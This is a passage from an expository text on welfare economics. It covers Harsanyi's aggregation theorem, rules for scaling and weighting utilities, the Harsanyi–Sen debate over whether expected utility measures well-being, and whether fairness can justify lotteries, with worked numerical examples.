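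Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule for a single list of preferences by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's theorem with strong Pareto and Independent Prospects. Suppose that person 1's scaled utility is 0.3 higher for lottery p than for lottery q, person 2's is 0.3 lower, and everyone else is indifferent. Impartiality then requires social indifference between p and q, so 0.3w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0 and the two weights are equal. Independent Prospects guarantees that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people.

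The proof is short because the choice of utility scale already contains the ethical assumption. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure of strength is a normative choice and that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. Someone for whom the best and worst outcomes differ by a minor inconvenience gets the same utility range as someone whose life is at stake.

### When an extra option reverses the choice

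To apply the 0-to-1 scale, we must also decide which outcomes to include when looking for each person's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag derive two answers. They require that the social preference satisfies expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity, and prove that no rule can combine these with both of the following:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of the available outcomes does not depend on preferences about unavailable ones.
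- **Menu independence.** Removing an outcome from the menu does not change the ranking of the remaining ones.

If we weaken one of these conditions and keep the other, exactly one rule survives in each case, provided that there are at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people:

| Rule | Outcomes that set the scale | Condition weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Menu-contingent utilitarianism | The available ones | Menu independence |
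| Setting-contingent utilitarianism | All possible ones, available or not | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

The weakened conditions apply only to outcomes that are "comparable" to the others, meaning that each person is indifferent between the outcome and some lottery over the rest. The lottery can differ from person to person. A comparable outcome is never anyone's sole best or sole worst, so removing it does not change anyone's utility scale.

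The equal weights come from a symmetrical case with three people and three outcomes, each worth 1 to a different person and 0 to the other two. Anonymity and the other conditions force a tie between these outcomes. By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum, so the tie means the three weights are equal. Adding comparable outcomes does not change the ranking of the first three, so the weights stay equal on the larger menu.

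Under the menu-based rule, an option that nobody chooses can change the winner. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 prefer x to y, while person 3 prefers y to x. We then add z:

| Menu | Outcome | Persons 1 and 2, each | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| | y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x, y and z | x | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| | y | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| | z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At first x wins by 2 to 1. With z available, y wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Persons 1 and 2 find z much worse than both x and y, so their preference for x over y is slight on the new scale.

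There is a good case for using this information. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022). Four of five children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and survives only under y. If we scale utilities over x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include four other possibilities, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys, the extra toy adds almost nothing to any child's scaled utility, and y wins by almost 5 to 4.

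But this argument does not support the reversal itself. The fifth child's life matters just as much when the four further possibilities are unavailable. If z shows that persons 1 and 2 hardly care about the difference between x and y, then y should also win when only x and y are available. The setting-based rule gives this result because it counts z as a possible outcome whether or not z is available.

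Anyone who defends the reversal has to hold that which options are available matters in its own right. Peitler and Schlag cite Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple but would take one if there were two. They see a similar role for availability in bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties could get from an agreement.

Arrow took the opposite view in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), that a rational community orders all the alternatives once and then picks the highest-ranked one available. Menu dependence also gives power to whoever draws up the menu. In the example, an organiser who wants y can get it by adding z, even though z has no chance of winning.

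Under the setting-based rule, the same problem arises with the list of possible outcomes. Suppose we add an unavailable outcome v, which is as good as x for persons 1 and 2 but terrible for person 3. If person 3's utility for x rises from 0 to 0.9 on the new scale, x scores 2.9 and beats y, which still scores 2.8. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining and the setting-based rule for public policy, where governments make a series of decisions that should be consistent with one another.

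They also show that the choice of scale can change which policy is recommended. In their example, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults, and a government considers banning different prices for the two groups. The ban would cut the students' consumer surplus (their gain from buying, measured in money) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The total rises, so the ban passes the usual test, which counts each dollar equally, as Negishi weights do. But the ban fails under the setting-based rule, which uses a scale from 0 for no gain to 1 for the gain from buying at cost. On that scale, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults rise only from 0.25 to 0.33, so the sum falls.

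### Comparing people by more than their preferences

Both approaches so far avoid asking who really gains more, a question we often ask in everyday life. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. To answer, we have to compare the friends' gains in utility, as a utilitarian sum also requires, but we don't need to know which friend is happier overall.

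Harsanyi suggests how we could compare different people's utilities. We write a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is their situation and R describes the traits that shape their tastes, such as their genes, education and experience. Because R contains everything that makes people's utilities differ in the same situation, the same function V applies to everyone. We know V only roughly, so our comparisons will sometimes be wrong, especially for people whose backgrounds are unlike our own. Harsanyi argues that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful, but accepts that we may be unable to make some comparisons. For example, we may be unable to tell whether admirers of an obscure art form enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

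In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a more definite unit: the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in their coffee cannot taste the difference between 2 spoons and 1.9999. Edgeworth based his weights on the same unit but assumed that it counts equally for everyone. Ng derives this equality from a majority principle, which holds that x is socially better than y if at least half of an even-numbered group noticeably prefer x and nobody noticeably prefers y.

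By taking a limit, Ng infers that social welfare stays the same if half the people gain one barely unnoticeable unit and the other half lose one. We can apply this twice to a group of four:

| Change | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so moving two units from person 4 to person 1 does not affect it either. The same holds for any two people, so social welfare is the unweighted sum of everyone's utilities in these units.

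This argument depends mainly on the majority principle, which treats a barely noticeable gain as equally important whoever gets it. If one person can distinguish twice as many steps between the same two outcomes as another, that person's interests count twice as much. A critic can object that perceiving finer differences does not mean having more at stake.

Ng's broader point against sceptics such as the economist Lionel Robbins is easier to accept. Almost everyone would agree that being thrown into boiling water is worse for one person than an ant bite is for another. Such judgements are too coarse to fix exact weights, but they can rule some out, including any that would let four children's extra toys outweigh a fifth child's life. Negishi weights and the 0-to-1 scale cannot provide this check, because neither uses information about how much gains and losses matter to one person compared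 with another.

### Weighted products as an alternative

If the utility scales are fixed and every utility at an efficient choice is positive, we can describe that choice as maximising a weighted product, u₁^a₁ × u₂^a₂, as well as a weighted sum. The exponents aᵢ are the weights.

Let e maximise a weighted sum W with positive weights wᵢ. We set each exponent aᵢ to wᵢeᵢ/W(e), which is person i's share of the weighted sum at e, so the exponents add up to 1. For any option u without negative utilities, the average of the ratios uᵢ/eᵢ, weighted by the exponents, is W(u)/W(e), which is at most 1. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the product of the ratios, each raised to its exponent, is also at most 1. Therefore no such option has a higher weighted product than e.

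In the running example, the half-half lottery between A and C has utilities of (8.5, 2) and maximises the sum with weights 4 and 3. The exponents in its weighted product are each person's share of that sum, 34/40 and 6/40, or 0.85 and 0.15. A, C and the lottery have the same weighted sum, but their weighted products are 0, 6.44 and 6.84, so only the lottery maximises the product.

Some efficient points again need several rounds of maximisation. If we add 1 to both people's utilities in the quarter disc, the point (1, 0) becomes (2, 1). No product with two positive exponents selects this point, because near it a tiny loss to person 1 allows a much larger gain for person 2. We can select it by first maximising person 1's utility and then maximising u₁u₂ among the points that remain.

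Che and colleagues prove that a point with positive utilities in a convex set is efficient exactly when it remains after successive rounds of maximising a product of utilities, with everyone's utility included in at least one round. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the set of logarithms is convex once we add all the points below it, so their theorem about maximising sums in rounds applies. They interpret each round as a bargain under Nash's rule, extended to people with unequal bargaining power.

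If we multiply utilities instead of adding them, the unit of each person's scale no longer matters, as we saw with Nash's rule. But adding a constant to someone's utilities can change which option wins, so we need a meaningful zero, such as the utility each person gets if they fail to agree, which Nash's rule uses.

Peitler and Schlag compare three bargaining rules in an example where two people must agree on a number a between 0 and 1. Person 1's utility is 1 − a, person 2's is a^0.4, and both get 0 without an agreement. One rule maximises the sum of the scaled utilities, and Nash's rule maximises their product. The rule of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get. From the slope of the boundary at each chosen point, we can calculate the weights and exponents that fit it:

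| Rule | Utilities | Ratio of weights in a sum, w₁/w₂ | Ratio of exponents in a product, a₁/a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scaled utilities | (0.78, 0.54) | 1 | 1.44 |
| Nash | (0.71, 0.61) | 0.85 | 1 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

All three choices are efficient, and each maximises both a weighted sum and a weighted product, so efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer sums. Requiring the group to follow expected utility does give one, because expected utility never ranks a lottery above all of its outcomes. Nash's product rule conflicts with this by ranking the lottery between A and C above both.

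## Judging whether the weighted sum measures welfare

Harsanyi presented the aggregation theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Sen objected that the numbers summed in the theorem, which represent people's preferences between lotteries, are not the same quantity as the well-being that utilitarians add up. The two argued about this in the 1970s. Sen did not question the theorem's proof. His objection would remain even if we knew how to compare one person's utility with another's, because it concerns the scale used for each person separately.

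### Numbers that encode choices between lotteries

Sen accepted that social welfare is a weighted sum if we measure everything in expected-utility numbers. But someone who denies that social welfare is a sum may have other numbers in mind. In an imagined dialogue that Greaves quotes, Sen's opponent asks what those other numbers could mean and is told, "They reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps." Harsanyi replied that people who rank policies by adding expected utilities, but refuse to call these utilities welfare, are only disguising their utilitarianism.

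Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate Sen's point with a choice about money. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Then

½U(1000) + ½U(0) < U(500),

which we can rearrange as

U(1000) − U(500) < U(500) − U(0).

The second line is only the first line rewritten, so it contains no information beyond the choice itself. It doesn't show that the second $500 would satisfy the person less than the first, because the person might gain just as much from the second $500 and dislike risk.

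Let the utilities of $0, $500 and $1,000 be 0, 6 and 10. An even gamble between $0 and $1,000 has an expected utility of 5, so a certain $500 is better. If we square every lottery's expected utility, the three amounts score 0, 36 and 100, and the gamble scores 25. Every preference between lotteries stays the same because we square after averaging. But the first $500 now adds 36 and the second adds 64, whereas before they added 6 and 4.

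Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, turned this into a formal objection. Any increasing transformation of expected utility represents a person's preferences equally well. If we transform everyone's numbers this way, the social ranking stays the same, but a weighted sum of the numbers no longer represents it. The weighted sum therefore depends on using expected utility to represent preferences, which the expected utility axioms do not require. d'Aspremont and Mongin likewise count the use of expected-utility numbers for individuals among the assumptions that give the theorem its ethical content.

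One defence of that choice is that it preserves information about risk. Mongin points out that other transformations change the standard measure of a person's risk aversion. But we can recover the measure by transforming the numbers back, as d'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge.

The philosopher John Broome argued that expected utility theory includes the operation of mixing two lotteries as well as a ranking of them, and that expected-utility numbers represent mixing as averaging. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that the critics had ignored this feature but finds that their objection still holds. It holds because the squared numbers also determine the score of a mixture, by a rule that is less convenient than averaging but just as definite. For example, an even mixture of two lotteries that score 100 and 0 scores (½√100 + ½√0)² = 25.

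### When utility is the square root of well-being

Suppose that well-being has its own scale, and that each person's expected-utility number for an outcome is the square root of their well-being. Two outcomes then compare as follows:

| Well-being of persons 1 and 2 | Total well-being | Utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (25, 25) | 50 | (5, 5) | 10 |
| (64, 0) | 64 | (8, 0) | 8 |

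An observer who gives both utilities equal weight satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions and prefers (25, 25), although total well-being is higher in (64, 0). This observer maximises √w₁ + √w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two people's levels of well-being. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this sum, while raising it from 63 to 64 adds about 0.06. The observer is therefore a prioritarian, someone who holds that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

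The priority comes from people's own caution. For each person, an even chance of 100 or 0 is only as good as 25 for certain, so they would give up half their expected well-being to avoid the risk. An even lottery between (64, 0) and (0, 64) gives each person an expected utility of 4, while (25, 25) gives them 5. Both prefer (25, 25), so by strong Pareto it is socially better than the lottery. If the observer is indifferent between (64, 0) and (0, 64), expected utility theory implies that each is as good as the lottery, so (25, 25) is better than both.

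If two people's utilities are the square roots of their well-being, an observer who ranks outcomes by total well-being has to break one of Harsanyi's conditions. This observer ranks the well-being levels (64, 0) and (0, 64) above (25, 25). By expected utility, the observer must also rank an even lottery between the first two above (25, 25), although both people prefer (25, 25). So under this assumption, the theorem is an argument against classical utilitarianism.

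The example shows only that utility and well-being could differ, not that they do. Mongin and Pivato complain that Harsanyi's fiercest critics confuse these two claims. The evidence gives the critics some support. In 1994, Mongin judged it mostly unfavourable to the idea that expected-utility numbers match strength of preference as experimenters measure it by other means. But he also held that only a normative claim could connect the two, and experiments alone cannot establish or refute such a claim.

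Harsanyi's other defence of utilitarianism, the impartial observer argument, has the same gap, because it also averages utilities rather than well-being. The observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's position and preferences. If the observer follows expected utility and adopts each person's own preferences when imagining being that person, the observer ranks options by the average of everyone's expected utility. In the example, the observer chooses 25 for certain over an even chance of 64 or 0, because the first has an expected utility of 5 and the second 4.

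The argument also has its own difficulties, which Mongin and Pivato review. We may be unable to imagine having the preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare. If observers set aside all their own preferences, it is unclear who is making the judgement. The philosopher John Rawls rejected the equal probabilities and favoured choosing the outcome that is best for the worst-off person. Later versions of the argument let observers form their own probabilities, but then different observers can arrive at different weights.

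### Starting from a classical utilitarian ranking

Sen complained that Harsanyi's theorem offers "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum is social welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, respond by adding such a concept. Earlier defenders of Harsanyi had proposed an axiom linking comparisons of gains in well-being to choices between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin object that this axiom comes too close to assuming what needs to be proved.

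They begin instead with an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, w₁ + … + wₙ, and has no view yet about lotteries. Each person's utility uᵢ only has to rank outcomes in the same order as their well-being wᵢ, so it can be any increasing function of wᵢ, such as its square root. The crucial assumption is that we can extend the observer's ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies expected utility and Pareto indifference.

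With two people, the argument runs as follows:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking has a social utility function V = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂, if we choose the zero points so that the constant disappears. Since each utility depends only on that person's well-being, we can write V as g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂).
2. For sure outcomes, V must give the same ranking as total well-being, so it is an increasing function f of the total. Therefore f(w₁ + w₂) = g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂).
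3. Now raise person 1's well-being by d and lower person 2's by d. The total stays the same, so the left side does too. The rise in g₁ must therefore equal the fall in g₂.
4. The fall in g₂ depends only on d and on person 2's starting level. If we keep these fixed, g₁ must rise by the same amount wherever person 1 starts. A continuous function that does this for steps of every size is a straight line. The same reasoning applies to g₂, and by step 3 the two lines have the same slope.

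Each person's expected utility is therefore their well-being measured with a different unit and zero. Square roots fail at the fourth step. If person 2 goes from 9 to 8, the square root falls by 0.17. If person 1 gains one unit, the square root rises by 1 from a starting level of 0, but by only 0.10 from a starting level of 24. No pair of weights can make both rises balance that fall.

Once the two scales coincide, Harsanyi's theorem implies that any other observer who meets its conditions also maximises a weighted sum of well-being. The weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

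The fourth step requires that well-being can vary continuously and independently between people. Fleurbaey and Mongin ensure this by assuming that outcomes are divisions of goods and the attainable levels of well-being fill a region with as many dimensions as there are people. Without such an assumption, the scales of utility and well-being can differ. If each person's well-being could only be 0, 1 or 3, utilities of 0, 1 and 2.5 would meet all the other conditions, because their sums would rank the outcomes in the same order as total well-being does. A second version of the theorem allows outcomes of any kind, but its classical observer already ranks lotteries by a sum of individual utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that the early utilitarians would have been comfortable with this.

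Most of the result depends on the assumption that the classical ranking extends to lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject this assumption, because he imposed the same conditions on every moral observer. They point out that Sen does not dispute those conditions in his objection. But someone who thinks that utility is the square root of well-being can reply that no such extension exists. Both people are then indifferent between well-being levels of (25, 25) and an even lottery between (100, 0) and (0, 100), but a classical observer who follows expected utility must prefer the lottery, because both outcomes have a higher total.

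The same method would support a prioritarian equally well. Suppose an observer ranks sure outcomes by √w₁ + √w₂, and this ranking extends to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions. By the same four steps, expected utility is then the square root of well-being, up to a choice of unit and zero. For given preferences over lotteries, at most one of the classical and prioritarian rankings can be extended in this way. Which one can depends on how people view risks to their own well-being, which the theorem does not determine. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's critique, not to have established utilitarianism. They do show that a classical utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions cannot treat expected utility as irrelevant to well-being.

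### Whether the dispute is about words

Greaves questions whether well-being had a definite scale before anyone adopted one. We may all agree which of two lives is better even if there is no fact about whether one improvement is twice as large as another. Similarly, suppose someone moving cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but no if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which is meant.

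Physics provides a real case. Isaac Newton's followers used the word "mass" for what relativity theory later split into two quantities. Textbooks now choose one of them by definition. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi did the same for "well-being", and considers three possibilities:

| What "well-being" meant before expected utility theory | What Harsanyi's theorem shows if its conditions are true |
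|---|---|
| A quantity on the expected-utility scale | Weighted utilitarianism is true |
| A quantity on some other scale | Weighted utilitarianism is false |
| No definite scale | Weighted utilitarianism is true once we adopt the expected-utility scale |

Greaves tentatively favours the third. If it is right, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, and Sen's demand for proof that utility measures well-being has no definite content. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility with temperature, which people could at first only rank but later learned to measure on a scale.

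The strongest support for this view is that a rival scale is hard to specify. We could count the steps of happiness between two states, or use some physical quantity in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire. Both proposals assume that well-being consists of happiness, and neither guarantees that equal distances on the scale matter equally to the person. A third proposal adds up the contributions of health, education, housing and so on. It works only if these contribute independently, which Greaves finds implausible. The expected-utility scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for the person's sake.

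Greaves also objects to Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach because, if "well-being" has no definite scale, their independent well-being numbers are only uninterpreted mathematics. Proving that these numbers match expected utility then does not establish what "well-being" means.

This diagnosis is convincing when the two sides agree about every choice. One observer may say that (25, 25) has more total utility than (64, 0), while another says that it has less total well-being but benefits the worse-off person. If they rank all outcomes and lotteries the same way, they differ only in vocabulary, so adopting Harsanyi's vocabulary cannot refute prioritarians who already accept this ranking.

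The disagreement is more than verbal if someone has independent grounds for a scale and wants to act on it. A classical utilitarian who is confident in the levels 25, 64 and 0 would choose (64, 0), and no definition of "well-being" removes that difference in choice. Greaves allows that some comparisons of gains are platitudes, such as that an extra $100 usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Such judgements are compatible with many scales, but enough of them could rule out the expected-utility scale. Greaves accepts that the case for indeterminacy is inconclusive.

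Critics who think that well-being has its own structure also need a way to describe it that does not depend on the choice of numbers. Nebel's framework in *Ethics without numbers* replaces numerical utilities with the well-being properties they are supposed to represent. This makes the critics' position easier to state, though they still have to say which comparisons of gains are true, and why.

### Preferences that include other people's welfare

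Greaves takes each person's ranking to express what is better for that person, whereas Harsanyi used preferences, which can also include concern for others. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi's view that expected utility and subjective utility are the same, but argues that adding up preferences can count someone's welfare more than once.

In Ng's example, person 1's utility is their own welfare. Person 2's utility is their own welfare plus half of person 1's:

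| Option | Welfare | Total welfare | Utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 7) | 9 | (2, 8) | 10 |
| y | (6, 2) | 8 | (6, 5) | 11 |

The sum of utilities favours y because it counts person 1's welfare one and a half times. Ng would choose x. If person 2 feels happier because person 1 is doing well, that happiness is part of person 2's own welfare and should count. Ng excludes any further concern for others, such as a parent's willingness to make a sacrifice that leaves the parent less happy overall.

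Weighting person 1's utility by one half and person 2's by 1 corrects the double counting here, because the weighted sum then equals total welfare. So even when both people's welfare is on the same scale, equal weights on their preferences may not give their welfare equal weight.

This correction can conflict with the Pareto principle if the concern is strong enough. Suppose person 1's utility is their own welfare, and person 2's utility is their own welfare plus twice person 1's. Person 1's utility then needs a weight of −1 for the weighted sum to equal total welfare. If a change raises person 1's welfare by 2 and lowers person 2's by 3, their utilities rise by 2 and 1, so both want the change although it reduces total welfare.

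### What remains if well-being has its own scale

Someone who denies that expected utility measures well-being can still learn something from Harsanyi's theorem. Mongin and Pivato note that the social ranking keeps an additive form even if we change the utility scales. If each person's utility depends only on their own well-being, and strong Pareto holds, the observer maximises

g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂) + … + gₙ(wₙ),

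where each gᵢ is an increasing function. How the observer trades off the well-being of some people therefore does not depend on how well off the others are. If (25, 25) is better than (64, 0) when a third person has 10, it is also better when the third person has 0 or 1,000. This excludes Rawls's rule of judging outcomes only by the worst-off person, because the two options would tie under it if the third person had 0.

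The functions gᵢ also have to depend on people's attitudes to risk, because each is that person's expected utility multiplied by a weight. This is hard to accept if some people are more cautious than others. Suppose person 1 ranks lotteries by expected well-being, while person 2 ranks them by the expected square root of well-being. An observer might maximise w₁ + 10√w₂, so that small gains to the two people count equally when both have a well-being of 25. But raising person 1 from 25 to 100 adds 75 to the sum, while doing the same for person 2 adds only 50. The same improvement counts 50% more for person 1, only because person 2 is more cautious. A different weight could make these two gains count equally, but then small gains would count unequally.

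One way to avoid this is to argue that a lottery is as good for a person as its expected well-being, even if the person prefers a safer option. If we then apply Harsanyi's theorem to what is good for people instead of what they prefer, utility and well-being coincide, and the theorem supports a weighted sum of well-being. But this requires a separate argument that caution about one's own well-being is a mistake. The alternative is to accept people's caution and reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. A classical utilitarian can then choose the lottery between (64, 0) and (0, 64) over (25, 25), but has to justify a choice that both people oppose.

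## Judging whether fairness can justify a lottery

People often draw lots for something they cannot share, and many think the draw itself makes the result fairer. No weighted sum of expected utilities can reflect this view if the utilities depend only on who gets what.

### Why a weighted sum never requires a lottery

Let W(x) be the weighted sum of utilities at outcome x. For a lottery p, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities, so the weighted sum is

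W(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x) = Σₓ p(x)W(x).

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The result is linear in the probabilities, so a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one outcome scores at least as high as the lottery. The lottery scores as high as its best outcome only if all its possible outcomes have the same score.

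A group that maximises a weighted sum therefore never has to toss a coin, though it may do so between tied outcomes, such as A and C in the running example under weights of 4 and 3.

### Diamond's objection: equal chances

Diamond (1967) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that this indifference to lotteries is unacceptable. Suppose two people want one indivisible good. Each has a utility of 1 with the good and 0 without it, and both have equal weight. Giving the good to person 1 produces utilities (1, 0), which sum to 1. A coin toss produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its expected sum is also 1. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a chance of getting the good.

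A strict preference for the toss violates the independence axiom. The observer is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we mix a 50 per cent chance of (1, 0) into each, the first becomes (1, 0) for certain and the second becomes the coin toss. By independence, the observer must also be indifferent between (1, 0) and the toss. Preferring the toss violates no Pareto condition, since person 1 would rather have the good outright and person 2 would rather have the toss.

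*Fairness and risk attitudes* sets out the same conflict by comparing the two policies in each state of the world. If the coin lands heads, person 1 gets the good under both policies. If it lands tails, the toss gives the good to person 2 instead, which the observer considers equally good. So the toss never has a better result, but the observer still prefers it.

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to evict passengers from an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A weighted sum of utilities can take the risk of partiality into account, because drawing lots leads to better outcomes if it prevents corruption. It conflicts with Diamond's view over equal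 footing, which matters to him even when the outcomes are the same.

### The opposite objection: equal results

An observer may instead care about equality in the final result. Given the outcomes P (0, 0), Q (1, 0), R (0, 1) and S (1, 1) from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, this observer prefers the even lottery on P and S to the one on Q and R, although both people are indifferent between the two lotteries. This preference violates Pareto indifference, but it can still satisfy independence.

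Mongin and Pivato use the terms "ex ante" and "ex post" for judgements before and after the uncertainty is over. Diamond's concern is ex ante and the concern for equal results is ex post, and they lead to different verdicts:

| Concern | Toss between Q and R, or Q for certain | Even lottery on P and S, or on Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Equally good | Equally good |
| Equal chances | The toss is better | Equally good |
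| Equal results | Equally good | The lottery on P and S is better |

Greaves treats Diamond's objection and the egalitarian objection as doubts about different assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. Diamond questions whether social preferences should follow expected utility theory, while egalitarians question the Pareto condition for lotteries.

### Giving up independence

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals, and strong Pareto and continuity for society. They replace independence with two axioms about lotteries p and q between which society is indifferent:

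- **Mixture symmetry.** Swapping the probabilities of p and q in a mixture makes no difference. A one-third chance of p with q otherwise is as good as a one-third chance of q with p otherwise.
- **Randomisation preference.** If someone strictly prefers p and someone else strictly prefers q, a fair coin toss between p and q is better than either.

They prove that a social preference satisfies all these conditions exactly when it maximises a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The function must be strictly increasing, and the midpoint between two equally good utility vectors must be better than both. For two people with non-negative utilities, one such function is

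W(u) = ½(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂.

If person 1 gets Diamond's good with probability p, the function equals ½ + p(1 − p). Giving the good to either person outright scores 0.5, and a fair coin toss scores 0.75, the highest possible. Replacing the ½ in the function's definition with 1 gives the square of the total utility, which ranks options as the sum does, and replacing it with 0 gives twice Nash's product.

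Mixture symmetry explains why the function is quadratic. Along the straight line between two utility vectors, a quadratic function follows a parabola. If the function has the same value at both ends, the parabola is symmetrical around the midpoint, so swapping the probabilities does not change the function's value.

A familiar objection is that society would never stop tossing coins, because if a toss is better than giving the good to person 1, society should toss again whenever person 1 wins. Epstein and Segal answer that society should judge the whole procedure, including the chance that person 2 has already had. A second toss if person 1 wins the first would cut person 1's overall chance to a quarter and lower the score from 0.75 to 0.69.

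They illustrate this with two people who share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. Society maximises the product of expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects a utility of 7. Suppose person 1 wins:

| After person 1 wins health | Utilities | Product | Expected utilities over the whole procedure | Product |
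|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | (12, 2) | 24 | (7, 7) | 49 |
| Give all the money to person 2 | (10, 3) | 30 | (6, 7.5) | 45 |

Society would break its promise to person 1 if it ignored the toss. It keeps to the plan if it takes into account that person 2 could have won, which would have led to (2, 12).

This answer is coherent, but it makes decisions depend on when we start counting people's chances. Harsanyi objected that nature already runs a lottery when it distributes genes and life histories, so an official one is superfluous. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can be enough. Suppose transplants became free of risk and cost, and society could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with a sick one. They would reject the swap, because people no longer have equal claims to healthy organs once nature has distributed them. But if an army must draft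 one of two people, their theory does not determine whether the army has to toss a coin or may draft the one with green eyes. The answer depends on whether society considers the two people's claims equal, which the theory takes as given.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, raises a more serious problem. Suppose a change in the climate will benefit either high or low latitudes and harm the other, and nobody knows which. Without the change, two people, one in each region, have utilities of (2, 2). With it, they have (4.2, 0) or (0, 4.2) with equal probability. By the quadratic function above, (2, 2) scores 12 and each possible result scores only 8.8. But both people have an expected utility of 2.1 from the change, which gives it a score of 13.2. Society would then prefer the change, even though it is certain to rank the result below (2, 2). Strong Pareto requires this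 preference, because both people expect to gain.

### Giving up the Pareto condition for lotteries

Fleurbaey argues that unanimous preferences between lotteries deserve less respect when they depend on ignorance. For example, two people are indifferent between (2, 2) for certain and a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4), but only because they do not know who will win. An impartial observer does not know who will lose either, but does know that someone will end up with 0 and that this person would choose (2, 2) if they were better informed.

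Fleurbaey therefore keeps only weaker conditions:

- **Dominance.** If one option has a better result than another in every state of the world, it is better.
- **Pareto for equal risks.** If two options always leave everyone equally well off, and everyone has a higher expected utility from one of them, that one is better.
- **Pareto without risk.** If everyone is better off under one certain outcome than under another, it is better.

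For each utility vector u, let e(u) be the level of utility that would be just as good as u if everyone had it. These conditions then imply that the option with the higher expected e(u) is better, because dominance lets us replace each possible result with one in which everyone has e(u), and everyone then faces the same risk.

For instance, e could be ((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)², which is 0 for P, 0.25 for Q and R, and 1 for S. The even lottery on P and S scores 0.5, while the one on Q and R scores 0.25, so the formula favours equal results. But Diamond's toss scores no more than giving the good to person 1.

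The formula also avoids a weakness of maximising the expected value of √u₁ + √u₂. An observer who did that would choose a utility of 0.4 for both people over the even lottery on P and S, because the expected sum is 1.26 for the first and 1 for the lottery. Both people would oppose this choice, although the lottery cannot make them unequal. Under Fleurbaey's formula, the lottery scores higher, with 0.5 against 0.4.

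The difficulty comes when only some people take a risk. Consider three options, each with a result that may depend on a coin:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Solo gamble | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Shared gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

The solo gamble affects only person 1, whose expected utility rises to 2.01, so it seems better than the safe option. The safe option is better than the shared gamble, which gives both people an expected utility of 1.99. The solo gamble should then be better than the shared one. But an observer who cares enough about equality prefers the result of the shared gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dominance implies that the shared gamble is better.

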